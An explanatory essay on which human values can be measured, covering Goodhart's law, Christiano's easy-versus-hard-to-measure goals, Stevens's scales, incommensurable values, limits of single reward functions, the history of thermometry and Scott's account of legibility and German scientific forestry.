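# Which human values can be measured, which cannot, and why it matters for AI

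## Measures, proxies and goods that resist measurement

People value some things that are easy to count, such as profit or the number of tests a program passes, and others that are hard to count, such as truth, legitimacy or a life that goes well. The difference matters wherever people use numbers to guide decisions. It has become a subject of AI safety, the study of how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it, because engineers build AI systems largely by scoring what the systems do and keeping what scores well.

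A widely cited statement of the problem in that field is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by an AI alignment researcher that sets goals which are easy to measure beside similar goals which are hard to measure:

- persuading someone, against helping them find out what is true (an example Christiano owed to Wei Dai)
- making someone feel less uncertain, against adding to their knowledge
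- raising reported life satisfaction, against helping people live good lives
- reducing reported crime, against preventing crime
- increasing someone's wealth on paper, against increasing their effective control over resources

A goal that is easy to measure often moves together with one that is hard to measure, which is why it looks like an acceptable substitute. Reported crime falls when there is less crime, but it also falls when victims stop going to the police.

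Christiano separates goals that are easy to measure from those that are not because trial and error needs a measurable result. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work, or can build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for actions that lead to a vote for Alice. These methods are powerful for any goal that someone can easily measure over a short time. But if the aim is to help Bob work out whether a vote for Alice would help create the kind of society he wants, there is no score to show which attempts worked. The helper has to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well. Christiano thinks data are still useful, but the helper needs that understanding to know what to learn from them.

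Christiano did not claim that these concerns were new. He wrote that easily measured goals are already easier to pursue, and that existing institutions already favour them. He expected machine learning to widen the gap between these goals and those that are harder to measure, because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and search very large spaces of possible actions.

### A school and its test scores

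Suppose the head of a school wants the pupils to understand mathematics. That understanding is the *target good*, the thing people care about. Nobody can observe it directly, so the pupils sit a test once a year. The test is a *measure*, a repeatable procedure that assigns numbers or ranks to things to reflect how much of some property they have. When the head uses the average score to choose textbooks or compare teachers, the score becomes a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the target good.

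*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. A mathematics test full of long word problems partly measures reading, so a pupil who calculates well but reads slowly will score below their ability in mathematics. Pupils may still get the same marks if they sit the test twice, but that shows only that its results are repeatable. Evidence of validity has to come from outside the test, such as the pupils' results on other tests of the same subject.

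ASCD's *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction* applies this check to American state tests. If the dramatic gains that some states reported on their accountability tests came from real learning, the same pupils should also have gained on other measures. Gains on high-stakes tests (tests whose results have consequences for schools or pupils) do not appear to carry over to tests with lower stakes. As an example, the article cites Harvard researcher Brian Jacob's analysis of Chicago's public schools, where mathematics scores rose by 0.30 standard deviations, or 12 percentile points, between 1993 and 2000. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether such a rise came from better mathematics or from practice at one particular test.

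*Optimization* means searching over possible actions or designs for those that score highest on a measure. A head teacher who tries three textbooks and keeps the one with the best results is optimizing a little, and a company that runs ten thousand lesson plans against last year's exam is optimizing much more strongly. The best scorer of three ordinary textbooks may well be the one that teaches best, but ten thousand lesson plans will probably include some that raise the score by other means, such as drilling the question types that come up every year.

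The head teacher can also count how many pupils attend and how many pass, but has much less evidence of whether they are becoming curious or fair-minded. The *measurability gap* is the difference in how well people can measure, and so pursue, different values.

### Four kinds of scale

Even a valid test's scores do not support every calculation. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard account of which arithmetic suits which numbers in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He was responding to a long dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. The British Association had appointed a committee to consider the question in 1932, and its 19 members still disagreed when it issued its final report in 1940. One member held that a law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus is meaningless until somebody explains what adding sensations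 together means.

Stevens thought the quarrel was about the word "measurement". He wrote that to measure, in the broadest sense, is to assign numerals to objects or events according to rules. Different rules produce different kinds of scale, and people measure many things that cannot be laid end to end or piled in a heap. Once we have a consistent rule, we can ask which kind of scale it produces. Stevens distinguished four kinds, and each allows everything that the scales above it in his table allow.

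| Scale | What the numbers record | Rescaling that loses nothing | Examples | Arithmetic allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-for-one swap of labels | Numbers on football players | Counting cases, finding the most common class |
| Ordinal | Greater or less | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Medians and percentiles |
| Interval | Equal differences | x′ = ax + b, with a positive | Celsius and Fahrenheit, calendar dates | Comparing differences, means, standard deviations |
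| Ratio | Equal ratios | x′ = ax, with a positive | Length, weight, counts of things | Ratios, such as "twice as long" |

The column on rescaling gives the principle behind the other columns. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains Stevens's reasoning that, because inches and centimetres represent length equally well, people should use only statistics that remain valid when one legitimate representation is exchanged for another. A day at 20 degrees Celsius looks twice as warm as a day at 10, but in Fahrenheit the same days are at 68 and 50 degrees, so "twice as warm" depends on where the scale puts its zero. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, however, equals a rise from 20 to 30 on both scales.

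Test scores are hard to classify in this scheme. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces Stevens's later version of the classification, from 1959, which lists raw scores as ordinal. He listed standard scores, which restate each mark as a distance from the average, as interval, but added a question mark.

This doubt affects how classes can be compared. Three pupils in class A might score 40, 60 and 95, while three in class B score 55, 62 and 63. Class A has the higher mean, 65 against 60. The examiners then change the weight of the easier questions, and the scores become 40, 75 and 95 in class A and 70, 77 and 78 in class B. The pupils' ranking is unchanged, but class B now has the higher mean, 75 against 70. If the scores carry only an order, both markings are equally legitimate, and there is no settled answer as to which class has the higher mean. Class B has the higher median under both markings.

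Stevens did not want to ban such averages. He observed that most of the scales psychologists use widely and effectively are ordinal, and that statistics improper for these scales often lead to fruitful results. The size of the error depends on how unequal the steps of the scale are. Some statisticians object to the scheme itself. Velleman and Wilkinson complained in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people were building it into statistical software without answering the early criticisms or taking account of decades of work in data analysis. It is probably safest to treat the four scales as a warning that a number may not support the conclusions drawn from it. This includes any average of ratings, whether of leather, teachers or happiness.

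### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking the good it stands for once people make the measure their target. For example, a test may measure pupils' knowledge reasonably well under ordinary teaching but much less well once teachers' pay depends on the results.

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in the United Kingdom. He originally claimed that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, sharpened this to the claim that every measure that becomes a target becomes a bad measure. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist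 Marilyn Strathern, as the blog post *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* notes. It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her article on the auditing of British universities. The audits she described dealt less with students' education than with the institution's provision for it, so they were already one step removed from the target good.

Goodhart described a tendency, while Hoskin's and Strathern's versions allow no exceptions. Goodhart's weaker version is easier to defend, because how far a measure fails depends on the measure, the choices open to the people or machines pursuing it, and the setting.

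*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even if a measure and a target good have risen together in the cases observed so far, the policy with the highest expected score may not be the best one for the target good. Across ordinary schools, high marks and good understanding may go together, but the lesson plan that produces the highest possible marks may be one that no ordinary school has ever used. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also uses teaching to the test to explain Goodhart's law, and compares it with overfitting, in which an AI model does well on its training examples and worse in new situations.

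### The argument in four premises

Christiano's pairs and Goodhart's law together suggest an argument about what will happen as people hand more optimization to AI:

1. The measures available today miss some goods that people care about.
2. AI optimization is strongest where someone can check the results cheaply and often.
3. The pursuit of measured goods can come at the expense of unmeasured ones.
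4. AI widens the difference between how well people can pursue measured and unmeasured goods, and does so faster than new measures close it.

Therefore, unmeasured goods lose ground.

The opening premise has a modest reading and a strong one. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists happiness, good judgment, meaningful experiences and human autonomy as values that are hard to define and measure, and calls on researchers to try to measure them. *Culture in the Code* (2026) makes the stronger claim that human flourishing itself resists formalization, and that deciding which of two outcomes better reflects it is a moral and political question that no search can easily settle. The argument needs only the modest reading, because a good that could be measured in principle but is not yet measured well is just as exposed for now.

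Premise 2, about where AI is strongest, rests partly on how engineers train models on answers that a program can mark. What people buy follows a similar pattern. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) reports that the first AI products to spread widely were for chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can check the output in seconds. In the paper's model, the cost of checking depends heavily on how long it takes to learn the outcome, which is milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for a venture capital investment. The premise would matter less if skill that AI gained on checkable tasks carried over fully to other tasks.

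Premise 3 can apply to a school in two ways. The school may move time and money from music, which is not measured, to mathematics, which is. Or the drilling that raises marks may put pupils off the subject. Hendrycks and colleagues make the second kind of claim about online platforms, where clicks and watch time are easy to record but often work against users' wellbeing. *Culture in the Code* adds a reason that applies even when the proxy is good. Drawing on Aristotle, it argues that many values have a right amount for a given person and occasion, which a system that always seeks the maximum will overshoot. The premise includes the word "can" because pursuing a measured goal may also help an unmeasured one. For example, a pupil who learns to read for an exam may come to enjoy books.

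Premise 4 compares two speeds. Christiano expected people to keep up for a while by recognizing problems and improving their proxies. Catalini and colleagues describe AI itself as a means of expanding measurement, since it turns unstructured material into data. They nevertheless forecast a widening "measurability gap", but they use that name for a narrower economic quantity, written Δm, which concerns tasks. Agent measurability, m_A, is the share of tasks that AI agents (systems that carry out work on their own) can do for less than a human wage. Human measurability, m_H, is the share of tasks whose results people can check within the budget available for checking. The definition is then

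Δm = m_A − m_H.

If agents could cheaply do 60 of every 100 tasks and people could affordably check 45, Δm would be 0.15, and at least 15 of the tasks agents could do would be too expensive for anyone to check. Catalini and colleagues expect Δm to grow because more computing power lowers the cost of automation, while human time and experience limit checking. Cheaper computing could therefore raise Δm without changing how well anyone can measure a good life, so a rise in Δm would not by itself establish premise 4.

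The conclusion also has a weaker and a stronger version. Premises 1, 2 and 4 support the weaker one, a relative loss, in which unmeasured goods may still grow but fall behind the measured ones. The stronger version is an absolute loss, in which people end up with less truth or less worthwhile lives than before. It would follow only if the possible harm described in premise 3 actually occurred and outweighed whatever AI does to help those same goods.

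## Goods that cannot be measured in principle and goods that are only hard to measure

The argument in four premises starts from the claim that today's measures miss some goods people care about. Whether better measures could fix this depends on why a good is missing. When people call something unmeasurable, they may mean any of these things:

- There is no quantity to measure. Two friendships may both be close without either containing some number of units of closeness.
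- The quantity exists, but nobody can reach it. London had a definite number of thefts on any given day in 1800, but most of them left no record.
- Somebody could reach the quantity, but only at a cost that nobody will pay. A school would learn far more about what its pupils understand if it gave each of them an hour's oral examination every week.

The school's problem is money, and new evidence might one day tell us more about the thefts. But if closeness has no amount, a number assigned to it will measure something else, such as how often the friends meet.

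### What a numerical scale requires

Stevens's four kinds of scale show what people may do with numbers once they have them. Measurement theorists also study what the things themselves must be like before numbers can represent them. Suppose a function u gives every item a number, so that

u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y.

Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so we can represent the items' ordering with numbers only if, of any two items, one is at least as good as the other. This condition is called *completeness*. Numbers are also *transitive*, meaning that if u(x) ≥ u(y) and u(y) ≥ u(z), then u(x) ≥ u(z). The ordering must therefore be transitive as well. For a finite list of items, these two conditions are enough for an ordinal scale, because we can line the items up from worst to best and number them.

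Not every relation meets these conditions. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) point out in *The case for comparability* that someone could use "more westerly" so that Tokyo is more westerly than New York, New York is more westerly than Istanbul, and Istanbul is more westerly than Tokyo. No numbers assigned to the three cities could represent that relation. A few philosophers think "better than" can be circular in the same way, but most accept that it is transitive and argue instead about whether it is complete.

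An interval scale must order the gaps between items as well as the items themselves, and the gaps must add up. If the step from a to b equals the step from d to e, and the step from b to c equals the step from e to f, then the step from a to c must equal the step from d to f. A ratio scale also needs a true zero. Weight has one, and it also has an operation that works like addition, since two one-kilogram weights together balance a two-kilogram weight. Nobody knows how to add one pupil's understanding to another's in this way.

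An indirect method, called *conjoint measurement*, uses trade-offs. Suppose success on a test depends on a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty. If replacing Ann with the abler Ben exactly offsets replacing question 1 with the harder question 2, and replacing Ben with Cal exactly offsets the same change of question, then the difference in ability between Ann and Ben equals the difference between Ben and Cal. Equalities like this must be consistent across all the pupils and questions. The data may show that they are not, so the claim that ability is a quantity can be tested.

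### Michell's charge against psychology

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, has argued for decades that other psychologists do not carry out such tests. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), he distinguished the scientific task of showing that an attribute is quantitative from the instrumental task of building procedures to estimate how much of it there is. Psychologists who claim to measure an attribute are committed to both tasks, but in his view they have adopted a definition of measurement that draws attention away from the scientific one.

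Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, went further and called psychometrics, the field that designs and analyses psychological tests, a pathological science. He meant that its practitioners accept the hypothesis that some psychological attributes are quantitative without seriously trying to test it, and then ignore that failure. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science*, attributed this partly to the ideological and economic benefits of presenting psychology as a quantitative science. He also thinks Stevens contributed by defining measurement so broadly that any consistently marked test measures something. Michell (2020), in *Representational measurement theory*, wrote that Stevens used this view of measurement to "rubber-stamp" psychology's ambition to count as quantitative.

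Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, accepted that Michell's arguments matter for classical test theory, which treats a score as a true score plus error. They thought the arguments largely irrelevant to item response models, which predict how likely a given person is to answer a given question correctly. In the simplest of these models, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

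P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

Observed answers can fit this curve or fail to fit it, so the model takes a risk that a bare test score does not.

Michell (2004) answered that claims to measure anything with such models rest on their weakest part, the assumption that errors follow a particular distribution. If pupils never made slips, each would answer every question below their ability correctly and miss every question above it. We could then rank the pupils from their answers, but we could not tell how far apart their abilities were. The model derives those distances from how often people slip and an assumed curve relating slips to ability. This is a serious objection to treating such abilities as measured on an established interval scale, but it does not show that ability is not a quantity. Michell's main complaint is that nobody has properly checked whether it is.

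### Two careers and a small improvement

Some goods may not meet even the condition of completeness. Philosophers call two such goods *incommensurable*, although Ruth Chang (2013) warns in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that the word covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Some writers use it when we can rank two things but cannot say how much better one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses the stricter sense, in which neither thing is better than the other and the two are not equally good.

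The standard example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person can have a successful career as a clarinettist or as a lawyer, and neither seems better than the other. It would be natural to call this a tie. Ruth Chang, who named the *small-improvement argument*, tests the tie by adding ten dollars to the clarinettist's salary. Call the original clarinet career A, the better-paid version A+ and the legal career B. The argument then runs:

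1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good, since anything better than A would then be better than B.

No function u that assigns each option a single number can represent these judgments. Step 1 rules out u(A) > u(B) and u(A) < u(B), which leaves u(A) = u(B). Step 2 implies u(A+) > u(A), so u(A+) > u(B), which contradicts step 3.

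A margin of error stops helping after the second raise. Suppose a career counts as better only if its number is more than 5 points higher. Then A+ is more than 5 points above A, and A++, the clarinet career after a second raise, is more than 10 points above A. But if B is still neither better nor worse than A or A++, it must be within 5 points of each, so A and A++ can be at most 10 points apart, which is a contradiction.

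Several numbers can represent the judgments, such as one for income and one for artistic satisfaction. One career then counts as better than another only if it is at least as high on both and higher on one, so the ranking is only partial. The economist Amartya Sen, whom Dorr and colleagues quote, made the same point about economic inequality. Statistical indices rank every pair of income distributions, but the ordinary idea of inequality has several aspects and may rank only the pairs on which those aspects agree.

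### Vagueness, parity and full comparability

One objection to the argument is that the careers do have a ranking, but we do not know it. The goodness of careers would then be a quantity that exists even though we cannot determine it.

John Broome instead blames vagueness. A man with thinning hair may be a borderline case of baldness, and counting his hairs will not settle whether he is bald. In the same way, it may be indeterminate whether the legal career is better than the clarinet career. Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. He compares a range of legal careers, from poor to splendid, with the same clarinet career. If incommensurability exists, the legal careers in the middle of the range are neither better nor worse than the clarinet career, and the edges of this middle zone are presumably blurred. A legal career at the upper edge is then definitely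 not worse than the clarinet career, but only borderline better. Broome's "collapsing principle" holds that if y is not better than x, and it is not determinately false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. By this principle the borderline legal career is better, so the edge cannot be blurred. Broome concludes that throughout the middle zone it is indeterminate which career is better.

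The collapsing principle is controversial. Dorr and colleagues, who agree with Broome's conclusion, give a counterexample in which sculptors are soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue. Halfway through, it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. The statue is certainly not lighter than its original bronze, so the principle implies that it is heavier. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. So, if the principle were true, only some of the crown would have joined the statue, which is absurd.

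In *The possibility of parity*, Ruth Chang (2002) accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that the two careers are beyond comparison. She thinks two things can also be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her example compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. It uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and a small difference in one respect should not turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. The argument looks rather like the claim that losing one hair never makes anyone bald, so one might appeal to vagueness here too. Parity may help someone to choose between two careers, but it does not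 restore a single scale, because one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another.

Dorr and colleagues make the fullest case that everything we can assess for goodness is comparable. Part of their argument draws on ordinary language. People who are told that Taylor's paper is not as good as Kyle's immediately conclude that Kyle's is better, which would be a mistake if two papers could be incomparable.

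They also build a chain of clarinet careers, each paying ten dollars more than the last, that begins with a career that is not good and ends with a good one. If the small-improvement argument works, it should work everywhere along the chain, so for every neighbouring pair there should be a legal career that is incomparable with both. But somewhere in the chain, a clarinet career that is not good is followed by one that is. A good legal career must be better than the first, and a legal career that is not good must be worse than the second, so no legal career is incomparable with both. Defenders of incomparability must therefore accept that the argument fails at this pair, which would be odd, or deny that a good career is always better than one that is not good.

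Dorr and colleagues think the premises of the small-improvement argument sound true because people hear "not better" as "not definitely better". One objection to their view is that it implies a single cent could turn a career that is not good into a good one. The view also gives little help to anyone designing a measure. Even if every pair of careers has a ranking, vagueness would stop us from saying what many of those rankings are, and a ranking doesn't show how large the differences are. On both the vagueness view and the parity view, a designer who sets one exchange rate between money and music is making a choice that the evidence does not settle.

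People have a practical reason to want that exchange rate. Suppose a clarinettist may choose either a musical or a legal career, and the two are incommensurable. She starts in music, moves to a legal job slightly worse than the one she could have chosen at first, then takes a clarinet job slightly worse than her original one, and finally pays a small sum to return to the original. Each step seemed permissible, but she ends up where she started with less money. Someone who ranked all four jobs by one number would not have made this series of moves. Broome replies that someone who has chosen one career should stick to it unless she is ready to disown the choice. Ruth Chang holds that committing to an option can create a reason to keep to it.

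### What a single reward number cannot express

Engineers often give AI systems such a number. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to get more of it. According to *Culture in the Code*, debates about aligning AI with human values rarely examine the assumption that values can be quantified. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that some aims cannot be expressed as a standard reward even when every part of them is measurable.

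In their setting, a reward R(s, a) depends only on the present state s and the action a, and not on what happened earlier. The system tries to maximize the expected value of

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Skalse and Abate treat a task as a ranking of all policies, because training rarely finds the very best policy and the reward has to rank the flawed ones correctly too. This definition matters. If the reward only had to make one chosen policy come out best, then some reward would do so for any policy that takes a fixed action in each state.

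Their first result is that a single reward can rank policies correctly on several aims only if the ranking comes from adding up the results on each aim with fixed weights. Suppose three policies earn (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) on two aims, and we want the policy whose weaker result is highest, which is the balanced one. With weights w₁ and w₂, the policies score 10w₁, 10w₂ and 5w₁ + 5w₂. The last score is the average of the other two, so no choice of weights can put the balanced policy above both. Apart from a few trivial cases, a single reward also cannot express a strict order of priority between aims, or an instruction to reach a set level of safety and then go as fast as possible.

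Caution about risk causes a similar problem. A person may prefer a guaranteed 5 units to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists represent this preference by making each extra unit count for less. Skalse and Abate showed that, when γ is at least 0.5, no second reward can make that adjustment for every possible course of events. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the system has already collected, and the reward does not take that into account. The problem can disappear in an environment where only one path leads to each state, but the engineers would then need to know the environment in detail, and their reward would not carry over to another one.

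Some instructions are about what remains possible, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". In a known building, engineers could list the rooms from which a robot cannot get back and penalize it for entering them. In a different building the list would be wrong, and no single reward expresses the instruction in every environment.

These theorems do not rule out machines learning such tasks, and Skalse and Abate cite methods that handle several rewards, limits on risk and some instructions about possibilities. But most methods that learn a reward from human behaviour or judgments assume a single standard reward, so they will misrepresent people whose aims have any of these forms. Incommensurable goods raise a more basic problem, because they can rule out the complete ranking of policies that the theorems on several aims start from.

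### How people learned to trust thermometers

People may be unable to measure a quantity for a long time and then learn how, as happened with temperature. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes this history in his book *Inventing Temperature*. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each thermometer maker used a private standard, according to NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*. Makers needed *fixed points*, events that always happen at the same temperature, such as the boiling of water. But to find out whether water always boils at the same temperature, they seemed to need a thermometer they could already trust. They had reason to worry, since water can become hotter than its normal boiling point without boiling.

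Agreement on fixed points did not settle the temperatures between them. The NYU notes reproduce Hasok Chang's comparison of thermometers filled with different liquids, all set to agree at 0 and 100 degrees Celsius:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

To decide which liquid gave correct thermometer readings, investigators had to know how each one expands as temperature rises, and they could not find that out without measuring temperature. Hasok Chang calls this the *problem of nomic measurement*, "nomic" meaning "to do with laws".

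Mixing water at different temperatures seemed to solve this problem. The forum discussion *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties* explains that 99 parts of freezing water and one part of boiling water should make water at 1 degree, and other proportions should give the rest of the scale. The method fails because the amount of heat needed to warm water by one degree varies with its temperature.

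In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that assumed much less. He compared thermometers of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers agreed well even when he varied the air inside them. A type of instrument that gives two readings for one temperature cannot be right both times, so Regnault could reject it without knowing the true temperature. He did not prove that air expands evenly, and according to the NYU notes, his tests reached only about 340°C. For the much hotter kilns of potters, each of the rival methods had little support, and the main reason to trust them was that they agreed with one another. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, eventually gave physicists a firmer basis by using the theory of heat to define temperature without relying on any particular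 substance.

Hasok Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. The HPS Podcast, which interviewed him about it, describes it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of inquiry to correct that position. Scientists learned to measure temperature without starting from an agreed standard to check their measurements against, so the lack of such a standard does not show that wellbeing or understanding cannot be measured.

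The history of thermometry gives less support to the hope that goods such as wellbeing and understanding will become measurable in the same way. Investigators of heat could repeat an experiment many times under nearly identical conditions, and they found events steady enough to serve as fixed points. Nobody has found a condition in which every person has the same wellbeing, and the numbers people give for their own happiness are also hard to compare. Pupils prepare for tests and learn from taking them, a complication that does not arise when measuring the temperature of water. Most importantly, the success of thermometry is evidence that temperature is a quantity. It would be circular to assume that wellbeing or understanding is one too and then cite thermometry as a reason to expect success.

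Regnault's test can still be useful for such goods. If two versions of an exam meant to measure the same skill rank pupils very differently, at least one version is faulty, and we can tell this without a perfect measure of the skill. Similar rankings would be weaker evidence that the versions measure the skill, because the same kind of drilling might raise scores on both.

### A test for placing a good

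The following steps sort a good into one of the three classes:

1. Say in what respect things are to be compared. Two careers that nobody can rank overall may be easy to rank for pay.
2. Find two very different examples that well-informed people cannot rank, and improve one of them slightly. If the improvement decides the matter, the examples were close to a tie. If several clear improvements in a row leave people just as unable to choose, and further information does not help, treat the good as having no single quantity.
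3. If the good passes step 2, suppose that money and time are unlimited. If someone can describe a procedure that would give consistent results and agree with independent methods, the obstacle is cost. If nobody can, the quantity is out of reach for now.

Step 2 does not distinguish incommensurability from deep vagueness or permanent ignorance, but anyone designing a measure should treat all three with the same caution. Passing step 2 supports only a ranking, and claims about how much better one thing is than another still need the kind of evidence Michell asks for. The answer in step 3 can change over time. In 1693, for example, nobody could have described a procedure for measuring temperature that would have passed.

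Whether the school can measure its target good, an understanding of mathematics, depends on how step 1 defines it. Finding out whether pupils can explain why a method for solving equations works is mostly a matter of time and effort, since a patient examiner could question each of them. Understanding of mathematics as a whole is harder to classify. One pupil may be inventive in geometry and another fluent in algebra, and making the second pupil slightly more fluent may not settle which of them understands more. The head teacher could report a separate result for each skill, but combining them into a single total would require weights that the examiner could not get by questioning pupils.

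## Legibility and the loss of local practical knowledge

An education ministry cannot send a patient examiner to question a million pupils, so it asks schools for marks on a standard test. *Legibility* is the arrangement of people, land or work into standard categories that a distant administrator can read and count. The term comes from James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, a book of 1998 in which the Yale political scientist tried to explain why so many well-meant government schemes went badly wrong. His argument has three steps:

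1. Officials simplify in order to count. They pick out the few features that matter to them, sort every case into standard classes and add up the classes.
2. They then reshape the world to fit the classes.
3. The scheme starts to fail, because it depended on things that the classes left out.

Scott doesn't object to step 1 itself. Every map leaves things out, and he thinks it makes sense to complain only when a map omits something its users need. The state's power comes in at step 2. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines, who wanted a complete list of taxpayers, ordered Filipinos to take permanent surnames from an official alphabetical catalogue. Each town received a few pages of the catalogue, and in some regions whole towns still have surnames that begin with the same letter. Teachers had to forbid pupils to use any other name, and officials could not accept documents that used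 one. But the new registers rarely recorded people's earlier names, so officials found it very hard to trace who had owned property or paid tax before the change.

### German scientific forestry

Scott's main example of all three steps is the scientific forestry that officials in Prussia and Saxony developed between about 1765 and 1800. They faced a growing shortage of wood, which threatened the state's revenue and might drive peasants to poach firewood. Foresters had traditionally divided a forest into equal plots, one for each year of the growth cycle, and cut one plot a year. But the plots held different amounts of valuable timber, so yearly income was hard to plan.

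Johann Gottlieb Beckmann made the first attempt at a more precise count of trees, on a carefully surveyed sample plot. His assistants walked through it side by side with boxes of coloured nails and marked every tree with the colour for its size, out of five sizes. They knew how many nails they had started with, so an assistant who set out with 500 of one colour and came back with 380 had marked 120 trees of that size. Foresters then scaled up the result to the whole forest and used assumed prices to estimate its revenue.

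Mathematicians calculated the volume of saleable wood in a standard tree, or *Normalbaum*, of each size by treating the tree as a cone. They checked the results against real trees. With tables based on this work, a forester could closely estimate a forest's stock, growth and yield. The tables left out the leaves that fed cattle, the bark people used in medicines, and the grazing and charcoal making among the trees.

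Foresters next made the forest resemble the tables. They cleared the underbrush and dead wood, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted large areas at the same time in straight rows. They replaced forests that had been about three-quarters broadleaf with mainly Norway spruce and Scotch pine. A crew with little training could now do the work by following a few rules, and foresters could test a fertilizer on rows of nearly identical trees.

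The first rotation, the period from planting a stand of trees to felling it, could take eighty years and was very successful. The new forests reversed the decline in the domestic wood supply and earned more from the same land, and much of the world copied the German method. But peasants lost grazing, food, raw materials and medicines.

The damage to the timber itself became obvious only after foresters had planted a second rotation of conifers. Scott quotes an account of pure spruce stands that fell by one or two quality grades over two or three generations, "a production loss of 20 to 30 percent". Scientists still do not understand all the causes. Without dead wood and litter, the soil became thinner and poorer. Storms could flatten trees of the same age and species all at once, and pests that specialized in spruce multiplied. The first spruces had apparently grown so well because they were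 using up fertility that the old mixed forest had built up.

The 20 to 30 percent decline is relative to earlier spruce. If the first stand yielded 100 units of wood, a later one yielded 70 or 80, which may still have been more than the mixed forest had produced on the same land. The figure therefore does not show that scientific forestry was a mistake, even as a way of growing timber. It does show that the first harvests overstated what the method could sustain, which nobody could have seen in the tables. Premise 3 of the argument in four premises concerns harm to unmeasured goods, and the peasants suffered that kind of harm. The case extends the premise because neglecting soil and insects eventually reduced the measured good, timber, as well.

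German foresters were also among the first to try to repair the damage. They put up nest boxes for birds that had lived in hollow trees, and raised ant colonies that local schoolchildren looked after. Scott points out that they still planted only a single species. He also admits that no forest ever matched the plan, because fires, storms and people looking for firewood interfered. Working foresters were also often less rigid than their models, so the story shows how simplification can fail but is weaker evidence of what happened to German forests as a whole.

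### Metis, tacit knowledge and dispersed knowledge

Scott thinks planners fail mainly because they ignore *metis*, his Greek term for knowledge that people can gain only from practical experience. According to legend, a Native American named Squanto told European settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. The rule in an almanac might instead be to plant after May 20. That date would need adjusting for hills, coasts and latitude, and a cautious publisher would probably choose one late enough to be safe everywhere. The leaves open when the ground and air have warmed, so the planting date under Squanto's rule changes with the place and the year.

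Formal systems depend on metis, or local practical knowledge, more than their rules show. Workers who want to put pressure on an employer sometimes "work to rule", following every regulation exactly and doing nothing else. Production slows drastically because the written rules leave out the shortcuts and improvisations that normally keep it going.

Metis overlaps with two better-known ideas. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term *tacit knowledge* for what people know but cannot fully put into words, such as how they recognize a face. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote about *dispersed knowledge*, the countless facts about particular times and places that different people hold. A shipper may know that a vessel is about to sail half empty. He could easily tell someone, but no central planner could gather all such facts in time to use them. Hayek thought prices largely solve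 this problem. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why the price rose.

Metis, or local practical knowledge, need not be tacit, since Squanto's rule fits into one sentence. Recognizing a face is tacit but isn't metis, because it doesn't require long local experience as piloting a harbour does. Prices can't replace the pilot's experience. A shipowner could infer from high fees that pilots are scarce, but not where the sandbars are. Scott shares Hayek's doubts about central planning but not his confidence in markets, since prices also reduce quality to a quantity and encourage standardization.

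People can sometimes turn metis into formal knowledge. Scott retells the story of a doctor who was remarkably good at diagnosing early syphilis but did not know how he did it. Two colleagues watched him examine patients for several weeks before they all realized that he was responding to a slight tremor in the eyes. Other doctors could then learn to look for it.

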